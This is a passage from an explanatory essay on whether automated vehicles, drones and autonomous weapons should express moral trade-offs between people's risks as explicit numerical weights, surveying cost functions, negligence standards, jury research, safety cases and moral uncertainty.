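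According to *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), the method requires ethicists to agree on which features matter, how far each option satisfies or violates each duty, and which option is better. Anderson and Anderson believe that machines should not make decisions that ethicists genuinely disagree about. This limit is sensible for a robot that can call a nurse, but a car about to hit someone cannot hand the decision to anyone else.

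People also agree most easily about extreme cases. Most would probably agree that a car should give its passenger a bruise, with a harm score of 0.02, to save a cyclist's life, and that it should bruise the cyclist to save the passenger's life. These two judgments show only that harm to the cyclist counts for between one-fiftieth and fifty times as much as the same harm to the passenger. Further cases could narrow the range, but people will start to disagree before it shrinks to a single value.

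Agreement about a case can also become outdated. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid because the society's code and the law have changed.

### Similar cases, conflicting answers and uncertainty

When two cases have identical numbers but opposite answers, GenEth detects the contradiction, which helps the ethicists see exactly where they disagree. They then have to add a feature, use a wider range of values or correct one of the answers.

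Kauppinen's racing students and his misdirected marathon runners could enter the road in the same place and at the same speed, yet he thinks the driver should treat them differently. A model could distinguish the two cases if it included a feature for whether the people had reason to think the road was closed, but a car may be unable to detect this and would have to guess.

Probability is another difficulty. Anderson and Anderson handle it in the software that calculates the scores, not in the principle. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 2 percent chance of killing a cyclist, and a certain death would score −2. Multiplying gives −0.04, which rounds to 0, so the score doesn't reflect the danger. Decimal scores would avoid the rounding, but each minimum would then act as a risk threshold, which is open to Huemer's objection.

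### The careful human driver

Courts use a related method to decide whether a driver was negligent. They compare what the driver did with what a reasonably careful person would have done, and earlier decisions help show what that means in particular situations. Widen and Koopman (2023) argue in *Winning the Imitation Game* that legislatures should create a legal category of "computer driver" so that injured people can sue a manufacturer for its software's negligent driving. Under the test Koopman and Widen propose in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, a court could find the software negligent if it took less care than an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have taken in similar circumstances.

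Safety statistics do not excuse negligence in a particular case. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that saving 1,000 lives does not entitle someone to commit a homicide. A company whose fleet halves road deaths would still have to answer for a car that runs a red light and kills someone. Koopman and Widen also want automated vehicles to be safer overall, but they don't think a better overall record excuses careless driving or shifting risk onto vulnerable groups.

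The standard is most helpful for judging how a car got into danger. Koopman and Widen give an example based on a real robotaxi crash. The robotaxi turns across the path of a speeding vehicle because a road marking requires that vehicle to turn off. The vehicle doesn't turn, the robotaxi stops in its path, and they collide. The other driver may be mostly at fault, but a careful driver in the robotaxi's place would have waited. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* applies Koopman's standard to a crash in Santa Monica during a chaotic school drop-off. Under that standard, what matters is whether the car was driving cautiously enough for the scene, not how quickly it reacted.

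When every option would injure someone, the standard offers much less guidance. A careful driver with one second left might brake or swerve, and a jury could excuse either. A design team has longer to think, but it still has no settled case to follow in deciding whom to hit.

Koopman and Widen suggest a simple constraint to use until people agree on something better. When the software calculates that the car is reasonably likely to hurt someone, the car may try to avoid or reduce that harm, but may not endanger anyone whom its current plan would have left unharmed. A car heading for a tree could not swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. In Millar's tunnel case, the car could brake but not steer into the wall, because the passenger was not already in danger. Koopman and Widen accept that this constraint may not minimise harm, but think it is defensible and fairly easy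 to program.

The constraint depends heavily on what counts as the current plan. In the tunnel case, if the planner's latest trajectory leads straight ahead, the child is already in danger and the constraint protects the passenger. It protects the child instead if the planner has just chosen to steer towards the wall, because the passenger is then the one already in danger. The same scene can therefore lead to opposite results a fraction of a second apart. Designers could avoid this by always comparing against straight-line braking, which would make the constraint very similar to Davnall's rule.

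## Should moral weight be written down as numbers?

Koopman and Widen's constraint lets developers program a car for emergencies without giving anyone's risk a number. The main argument for writing the numbers down anyway has three steps:

1. A planner that selects among trajectories trades people's risks against each other, whatever its designers intended.
2. If the designers write the trade-off down, outsiders can inspect it, test it and argue for a different one.
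3. People exposed to a danger should be able to do this, so designers should write the trade-off down.

In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander support the third step by appealing to informed consent. If a developer puts passengers' safety before pedestrians', both groups need to know this before they can accept the risk. Pedestrians cannot really refuse to share a street with such cars, but those who know about the developer's choice can at least demand a different one.

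### Does every planner apply a weight?

A planner's choices reveal a weight only if they are consistent. Suppose a car on a narrow street could move left, which would raise its passenger's risk by 4 units and lower a cyclist's by 3. It stays where it is, so the cyclist's risk counts for less than 1.33 times the passenger's. On a wider street, moving left would again raise the passenger's risk by 4 units but lower the cyclist's by only 2. If the car moves there, the cyclist's risk must count for more than twice the passenger's, so no single weight fits both choices.

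The planner still traded one person's risk against another's on both streets, but inconsistently. If it had moved on the narrow street and stayed put on the wide one, the passenger would have faced the same total risk and the cyclists would have been 1 unit safer. When both situations are equally common, the inconsistency puts cyclists in more danger without helping anyone. This gives designers a reason to add a weight to software that has none.

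Some variation in the exchange rate between two people's risks is justified. The cyclist on the narrow street may have ridden through a red light, or the designers may have chosen the equality rule, which makes the rate depend on who is already worse off. The designers should then write down the rule and its conditions, because a single number would be inaccurate. If a network trained on recorded driving controls the car, the rate may vary for no good reason, for example because a shadow fell across the road. The developers would have to change how the car drives before they could write down a rule.

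### What a written number can hide

Suppose a manufacturer announces that a cyclist's risk counts double, but its software scores injuries to cyclists with a curve fitted to people inside cars. For an impact where the correct score is 0.5, the curve gives 0.11. The cyclist's weighted harm is then 2 × 0.11 = 0.22, so in effect the cyclist counts 0.44 times as much as a passenger whose injuries the software scores correctly. The announced weight is accurate, but it misleads anyone who relies on it. The exponent γ in the Munich planner can hide a judgment in the same way.

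Other trade-offs are outside the cost function. Menon and Alexander give the example of object-detection software. If developers make it more sensitive, it misses fewer people, but the car brakes more often for "phantom" objects, which can cause a collision. The sensitivity setting therefore shifts danger between pedestrians and the people in the car behind, although it looks purely technical.

A single figure for overall safety can hide even more, including the danger added by one feature. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which a manufacturer adds a safety feature such as automatic emergency braking and then an automated driving function that makes the car more dangerous again. The car may still be safer than the average vehicle on the road, because many vehicles lack the braking feature. They cite an analysis by Noah Goodall in which early users of one automation feature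 had an estimated 11 percent more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment.

Inspection therefore requires more than a list of weights. A developer could also publish how the car behaves in standard test scenes, including how much it will raise a passenger's risk to remove a given risk to a cyclist. A tester can check that figure against independent estimates of risk, whatever formula the software contains. Publication matters too, because outsiders can hardly dispute a weight that only the manufacturer's engineers can read.

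### Lives and injuries without a common measure

Some philosophers hold that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that no scale ranks them as better, worse or equal. Joseph Raz proposed a test for this in 1986. Suppose you judge that going blind is neither worse nor better than losing the use of your legs. If the two were equally bad, adding a broken finger to the blindness would make it the worse outcome. Most people would still be unable to say which was worse, so the two were not equally bad either. A harm score puts both injuries on one scale, so it must rate one as worse or both as equal, even though most people would make neither judgement.

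A planner must still choose when its two remaining trajectories carry these two risks. Raz's test shows that no exact ratio is correct, but most ratios are clearly wrong, since nobody thinks blindness is as bad as a bruise. Designers could record that blindness counts for between, say, 0.7 and 1.4 times as much as losing the use of one's legs. They should then use one value from this range in every car, because switching between values can create the same waste as on the two streets. The designers could acknowledge that the value is partly arbitrary.

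### Precision that the data lack

Gerdes and Thornton doubt that detailed calculations of crash outcomes are very useful when a car cannot reliably identify what is in front of it. The software may be unable to detect a person's posture or which way a cyclist is facing. If the planner estimates a risk of 0.003 for the passenger and 0.002 for the cyclist, and either figure could be wrong by a factor of two, the estimates don't establish who is in more danger. There would then be no point in raising the cyclist's moral weight from 1.4 to 1.5.

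The objection applies more to the risk estimates than to the weights. A weight of 1.5 is a decision, like a speed limit, so it cannot be inaccurate in the way a measured distance can. Rules have the same problem, because a car that ranks pedestrians above vehicles must first recognise a pedestrian. Gerdes and Thornton reserve weights for rougher purposes. They suggest that an automated taxi could put more weight on comfort, and an ambulance could keep a wider margin from pedestrians.

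Designers can use round numbers and publish the likely error in the estimates beside them. When that error is larger than the difference between two trajectories' estimates, a simple default such as braking makes more sense than comparing them to three decimal places.

### Persons and quantities

Kant distinguished things, which have a price and can be replaced by something equivalent, from persons, who have dignity and no equivalent. On this view, a formula that adds up people's risks treats each person as an amount that a larger amount can outweigh. The German court's 2006 judgment on hijacked aircraft rests on a similar idea.

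If it is wrong to offset one person against another, it is equally wrong when a neural network does so without a written record. The objection is then to the trade-off, which a written record at least exposes. Numbers can also express equal status. A cost function that gives everyone a weight of 1 shows that the designers have not discounted anyone, and a court can check this more easily than a promise to respect human dignity.

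But writing down unequal weights may itself insult people. If a published factor of 0.6 applies to cyclists without helmets, they can see that they count for less, and this may insult even those who never encounter the car. This is a good reason not to give people unequal weights without a justification they could accept, but not a good reason to apply the same factor secretly.

### Written trade-offs in court

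The most practical objection is that a company that writes its reasoning down may face larger damages in court. In 1973 the engineer Edward Ivey estimated for General Motors how much it was worth to prevent deaths in fuel-tank fires. Using $200,000 per death, he arrived at $2.20 per new car, but he cautioned that a human life was beyond value. In a 1999 trial over a burning Chevrolet Malibu, the plaintiffs argued that a safer tank position would have cost $8.59 per car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. One juror felt that people were "just like numbers" to the company.

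Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, replies that General Motors used the wrong value for a life. At $7 million per life, the research estimate at the time of the trial, preventing the fires would have been worth about $77 per car, so the company should have moved the fuel tank.

Viscusi ran two experiments, with 489 and 206 people eligible for jury service, to test whether a better analysis would satisfy a jury. Each participant read one version of a case in which a carmaker could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing a vehicle's electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million, which is $400 per vehicle or $4 million per life saved. The victims' families had already received $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since corrected the design. After reading standard jury instructions, participants decided whether to award punitive damages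 and how much.

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, as in court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the road safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that played no part in the decision | 89% | $3 million |
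| Analysis presented as part of a wider safety programme | 76% | $1 million |

The company that valued lives most highly received the largest penalty. Viscusi suggests that its figure served as an anchor, a starting point that participants felt they had to exceed to make the company care more about safety. In the last version, participants also learned that similar analyses had led to stronger doors and stability controls, and that the company had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. This explanation brought the median award back to the level for a company that had done no analysis.

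The evidence is stronger for the size of awards than for their frequency. In the abstract of *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), Viscusi writes that risk analyses make punitive damages more common, but in his 2015 account of the same experiment he reports no change. The second experiment had little more than 100 people in each version, so the drop from 85 to 76 percent could be due to chance. Participants answered a survey and did not deliberate as a jury would. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun considers the result unsurprising after the controversy over the Ford Pinto, in which Ford had decided against an $11 safety change on the basis of a similar calculation.

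These companies all left a known danger in place to save money. The experiments did not include a trade-off between two people's safety, which is what a planner's moral weights express. Jurors may be more forgiving when the alternative would have endangered someone else. The government's figure has also risen to $14.2 million per life. At that value, ten lives would be worth $142 million, so the same analysis would recommend the $40 million change.

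Failing to write down safety analyses can also do harm. After faulty ignition switches in General Motors cars caused at least thirteen deaths, the company commissioned an investigation whose 315-page report mentioned no safety studies of the switch. Officials avoided the word "defect", and in the "GM nod" everyone at a meeting agreed to act while knowing that nobody would. The regulator fined the company $35 million in 2014. Viscusi thinks that car companies probably learned from earlier verdicts not to write such analyses, which is plausible but hard to prove.

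He proposes a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that follow the government's method and use its value of a statistical life. If the analysis showed that a safety feature cost more than it was worth, the company could present the analysis in its defence, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. A company that ignored an analysis showing that the feature was worth its cost would get no protection. Lawmakers could extend this to moral weights, but they would first need an official method for setting them. Otherwise the protection would cover whatever weights the manufacturer preferred.

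### Ranges and sensitivity tests

A committee that cannot agree on one weight may still agree on a range. Suppose its members accept that a cyclist's risk should count for between one and two times a passenger's, and the planner finds these trajectories:

| Trajectory | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Cost at weight 1 | Cost at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Q | 6 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
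| R | 7 | 5 | 12 | 19 |

R is worse than Q for both people, so the committee can reject R without agreeing on a weight. The disagreement affects only the choice between P and Q, which changes at a weight of 1.5.

A sensitivity test repeats the comparison over many simulated scenes. If the car makes the same choice at both ends of the range in 9,900 of 10,000 scenes, the committee can concentrate on the other 100. It should also check how severe the possible injuries are, since those 100 scenes may include most of the deaths. Engineers need to vary the harm scores and other settings at the same time, because a weight that has little effect under one set of assumptions may have a large effect under another.

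The cars still need a single value for each moral weight, but a range shows how closely people agree on it and whether further argument would change how the cars drive.

### Uncertainty about which moral view is right

Designers may also be unsure which moral theory is correct. In a 2017 chapter on automated vehicles, Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim proposed treating this doubt like uncertainty about facts. Designers would assign each theory a probability of being right, score each action under each theory, and choose the action with the highest expected score. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord call this maximising expected choiceworthiness in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

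Suppose a car can either stay on course and kill its two passengers or swerve and kill one bystander. The designers are 60 percent confident that only the number of deaths matters, and 40 percent confident that killing a bystander to save others is much worse than letting the passengers die.

| Action | Score if only numbers matter (60%) | Score if bystanders have special protection (40%) | Expected score |
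|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Swerve | −1 | −10 | −4.6 |

The car stays on course, even though its designers think swerving is probably right, because the method accounts for how serious a mistake would be. People do the same when they buy fire insurance for a house that will probably never burn.

This result depends on the score of −10 for killing the bystander. If that score were anything above −3.5, the car would swerve. The number doesn't come from either theory, because each ranks actions only by its own standard. The designers could instead give each theory's best action a score of 1 and its worst 0. Swerving then has an expected score of 0.6 and staying on course 0.4, so the car would swerve. If a theory prohibits killing a bystander absolutely, with a score of minus infinity, the car would stay on course even if that theory had only a one-in-a-million chance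 of being right.

The probabilities are also hard to justify. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus modelled moral uncertainty for transport policy with a latent class method, which sorts people into groups by their choices. If designers use a group's size as the probability that its view is correct, they treat popularity as evidence of moral truth. Critics see the same mistake in survey-based weights.

Accounting for moral uncertainty therefore requires writing down more numbers than an ordinary cost function does. This approach helps designers who accept numbers but disagree about moral theories, but it offers little to anyone who objects to expressing moral weight as numbers.

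### A safety case for ethical assumptions

Designers can also record their judgments in words. Safety engineers already write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Each claim needs evidence, and a regulator can challenge the claim or the evidence. British law requires developers to reduce a system's risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Menon and Alexander point out that several designs can meet this standard while distributing risk differently. They add that engineers have had no established way to record an ethical reason for choosing one of them.

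Ten proposed "risk profiles" describe different ways for an automated car to reduce risk. One profile reduces the most likely harms first, and another the most catastrophic ones. Two others concern fairness. Suppose human drivers expose cyclists to 10 units of risk and car occupants to 4, and an automated car can remove 4 units in total. Fairness in improvement removes 2 from each group, which leaves 8 and 2. Fairness in outcome starts with the group in most danger, so it removes all 4 from cyclists and leaves 6 and 4.

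The safety case then makes five main claims:

- The engineers followed a professional code of conduct.
- They specified the ethical principles behind the car's behaviour, and these fit the law and social norms where it will drive.
- They turned the principles into a risk profile and the profile into design requirements.
- Tests show that the car satisfies these requirements.
- The developer looks for later changes in the car's behaviour or surroundings that conflict with the principles, and corrects them as far as is reasonably practicable.

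This can expose a decision that a list of weights would miss, such as how sensitive to make the detection software. It can also expose an illegal decision. For example, one of Menon and Alexander's illustrations gives avoiding children priority over avoiding adults in a dilemma, and a German developer who recorded that priority would have to explain how it complies with section 1e of the Road Traffic Act.

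The template lets developers record self-interested motives, such as reducing frequent minor crashes to protect their reputation. Menon and Alexander allow this deliberately, so that the document shows the real reasons. They had not yet applied the template to a complete vehicle. The larger weakness is that "give priority to cyclists" does not specify how much extra risk to a passenger is acceptable. Two developers could write the same sentence and build very different cars, so a safety case works best when it includes numbers.

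### A political decision

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, think designers are treating a political question as a moral one. On their view, a moral question is about what I should do with regard to other people's interests, while a political question is about what we should do given our shared ends and means. They discuss Himmelreich's case of someone late for a meeting who can pay to override some of the car's safety features. Whether the passenger should pay is a moral question, but whether the law should allow it is a political one. How software should weigh safety against mobility or the environment is also a political question.

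This explains why no engineer's private moral view should settle the matter, however well reasoned, but it does not make the outcome fair. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues let each community choose and rank its own ultimate ends, and judge the community's politics by how well they promote those ends. A community where most people drive could rank short journeys above cyclists' safety and succeed by this standard. Children and visitors also face the risk without a vote, so individual rights have to limit what the majority may choose.

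A political decision can be expressed in numbers, but it doesn't have to be. Legislators can vote more easily on a maximum risk or a required result in a test scene than on a clause about appropriate care, because they know what they are approving. But vague wording sometimes makes agreement possible. The German Ethics Commission could condemn offsetting victims and still accept programming that reduces injuries, but having to choose a ratio might have split its members. A parliament could set the limits and tests and let developers find weights that satisfy them.

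### Where a failing drone comes down

Aviation regulators already work with explicit numbers for casualties. For drones, the guidelines of JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, aim for no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. A simple estimate of the expected deaths per flight hour is

E = λ · ρ · A · d

Here λ is the number of crashes per flight hour, ρ is the number of unprotected people per square metre, A is the area the falling drone would hit, and d is the probability that a person in that area dies. Suppose a drone crashes once every 10,000 flight hours, hits 8 square metres and kills half the people in that area. Over a suburb with 1,000 people outdoors per square kilometre, E is 0.4 per million hours, which meets the target. Over a city centre with 5,000 people outdoors per square kilometre, E is 2 per million hours, so the operator needs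 a more reliable drone, a parachute or another route.

The same arithmetic can be used to choose where a failing drone lands. Software can store a map of population density and possible landing sites, and calculate which sites the drone can still reach. Suppose the drone in the earlier example can land immediately in a car park with 0.002 people per square metre, where the expected number of deaths is 0.002 × 8 × 0.5 = 0.008. It could instead try to reach an empty football pitch, but with a 20 percent chance of falling short into a street with 0.02 people per square metre. The expected number of deaths is then 0.2 × 0.02 × 8 × 0.5 = 0.016, so the car park is the better choice. The pitch is better if the chance of falling short is below 10 percent.

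Now suppose the drone can also reach a river, where the expected number of deaths is 0.0001 but the operator would lose a $20,000 machine. An operator who programs it to use the car park accepts 0.0079 more expected deaths to save $20,000, and so values a life at no more than about $2.5 million, far below the US government's value of a statistical life. The drone's behaviour implies this limit even if nobody writes it into the software.

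Numerical weights are easier to accept for drones than for cars. A drone usually carries nobody, so its designers don't have to weigh a passenger against a bystander, and they know the people below only as a density on a map. But a target for total deaths can still distribute risk unfairly. Suppose a delivery company can fly over a hamlet of 100 people or a town of 10,000, each spread over one square kilometre. Each person faces the same danger on either route, so flying over the hamlet causes one-hundredth as many expected deaths, and the hamlet receives all the flights. With 500 flights a day, each taking a minute to cross, a resident who was always outdoors would have a 1.2 in a million chance of being killed each year.

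Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an individual risk of death below about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable, so this case is borderline. A separate limit for each person would make the company spread the flights over several routes. US rules for commercial rocket launches combine a collective limit with an individual one, allowing at most 0.0001 expected casualties among the public as a whole and a one in a million chance of any individual becoming a casualty.

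### Proportionality in war

The argument for numbers is much harder to make for weapons. The rule of proportionality in the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The rule resembles a cost function because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, but the treaty gives no unit for military advantage and no rate for converting between the two.

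A formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage would be hard to write, because the advantage depends on plans and events that a weapon's sensors cannot detect. Destroying a bridge, for example, may be decisive on the morning of an offensive and worthless after a ceasefire that afternoon. Lawyers usually judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available, and reasonable commanders can disagree about close cases. Attackers could also treat every death below a fixed ratio as permitted.

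Armed forces use numbers for narrower purposes. US forces have set casualty thresholds above which an attack needed a more senior commander's approval. Such a threshold determines who must make the judgment, and an attack below it can still be unlawful.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons in the late 2000s. This software would check every proposed use of force before the machine acted. It would first block any action that broke constraints from the laws of war or the rules of the mission. It would then estimate the harm to civilians, look for an option that reduced it, and withhold force if the harm remained too high for the military importance of the target. Arkin hoped such a machine could follow the law more reliably than soldiers do, since it would not act out of fear or anger.

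The proposal assumed that other software could reliably tell fighters from civilians, and could recognize fighters who were surrendering or wounded. It also assumed that people could express the relevant law as constraints, and that someone would supply figures for each target's importance and how much civilian harm it could justify. The last assumption leaves the hardest part of proportionality to whoever supplies the figures. The governor can apply them consistently, but it cannot show that they were right or that they still hold when circumstances change during the mission.

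A weapon also differs from a car in an emergency because it can usually hold its fire. Holding fire may endanger soldiers or civilians whom the attack would have protected, but a designer can require it as the default whenever the case is unclear. The argument that a machine must trade risks anyway is therefore much weaker for weapons. Writing down the assumptions behind an attack still helps investigators, but it does not justify letting software make the final judgment.

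### The four approaches compared

For road vehicles, the table compares explicit cost models with the other three approaches on the points that matter most for this dispute.

| | Explicit cost model | Strict rules | Weights learned from people | Principles from settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Multiplies it by harm, and can add limits or tail measures | Needs a threshold or tolerance | Often missing from surveys, and implicit in recorded driving | Mostly handled in the scores, outside the principle |
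| Consistency | High with fixed weights, though some terms depend on whom the sensors detect | High, but a tiny difference in risk can decide a choice | High for averaged survey weights, uncertain for copied driving | Contradictory cases come to light, but learned clauses can rank options inconsistently |
| Ease of inspection | Weights are readable, but harm scores and scaling need tests | Easy for a short list, hard for 200 rules | Survey weights are readable, but a neural network needs extensive testing | Critics can trace each clause to its cases |
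| New situations | Always gives an answer, which may be bad if an input is wrong | May have no suitable rule, or apply one too rigidly | Extends patterns from situations that may be very different | Reasons by similarity, so a missing case can mislead it |
| Who sets the values | Engineers, unless a public body does | Legislators, regulators or engineers | Respondents or drivers, and whoever selects the data | Ethicists, courts or professional boards |

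A real system can combine several columns, as the Munich planner does when it uses survey weights within its strict validity levels.
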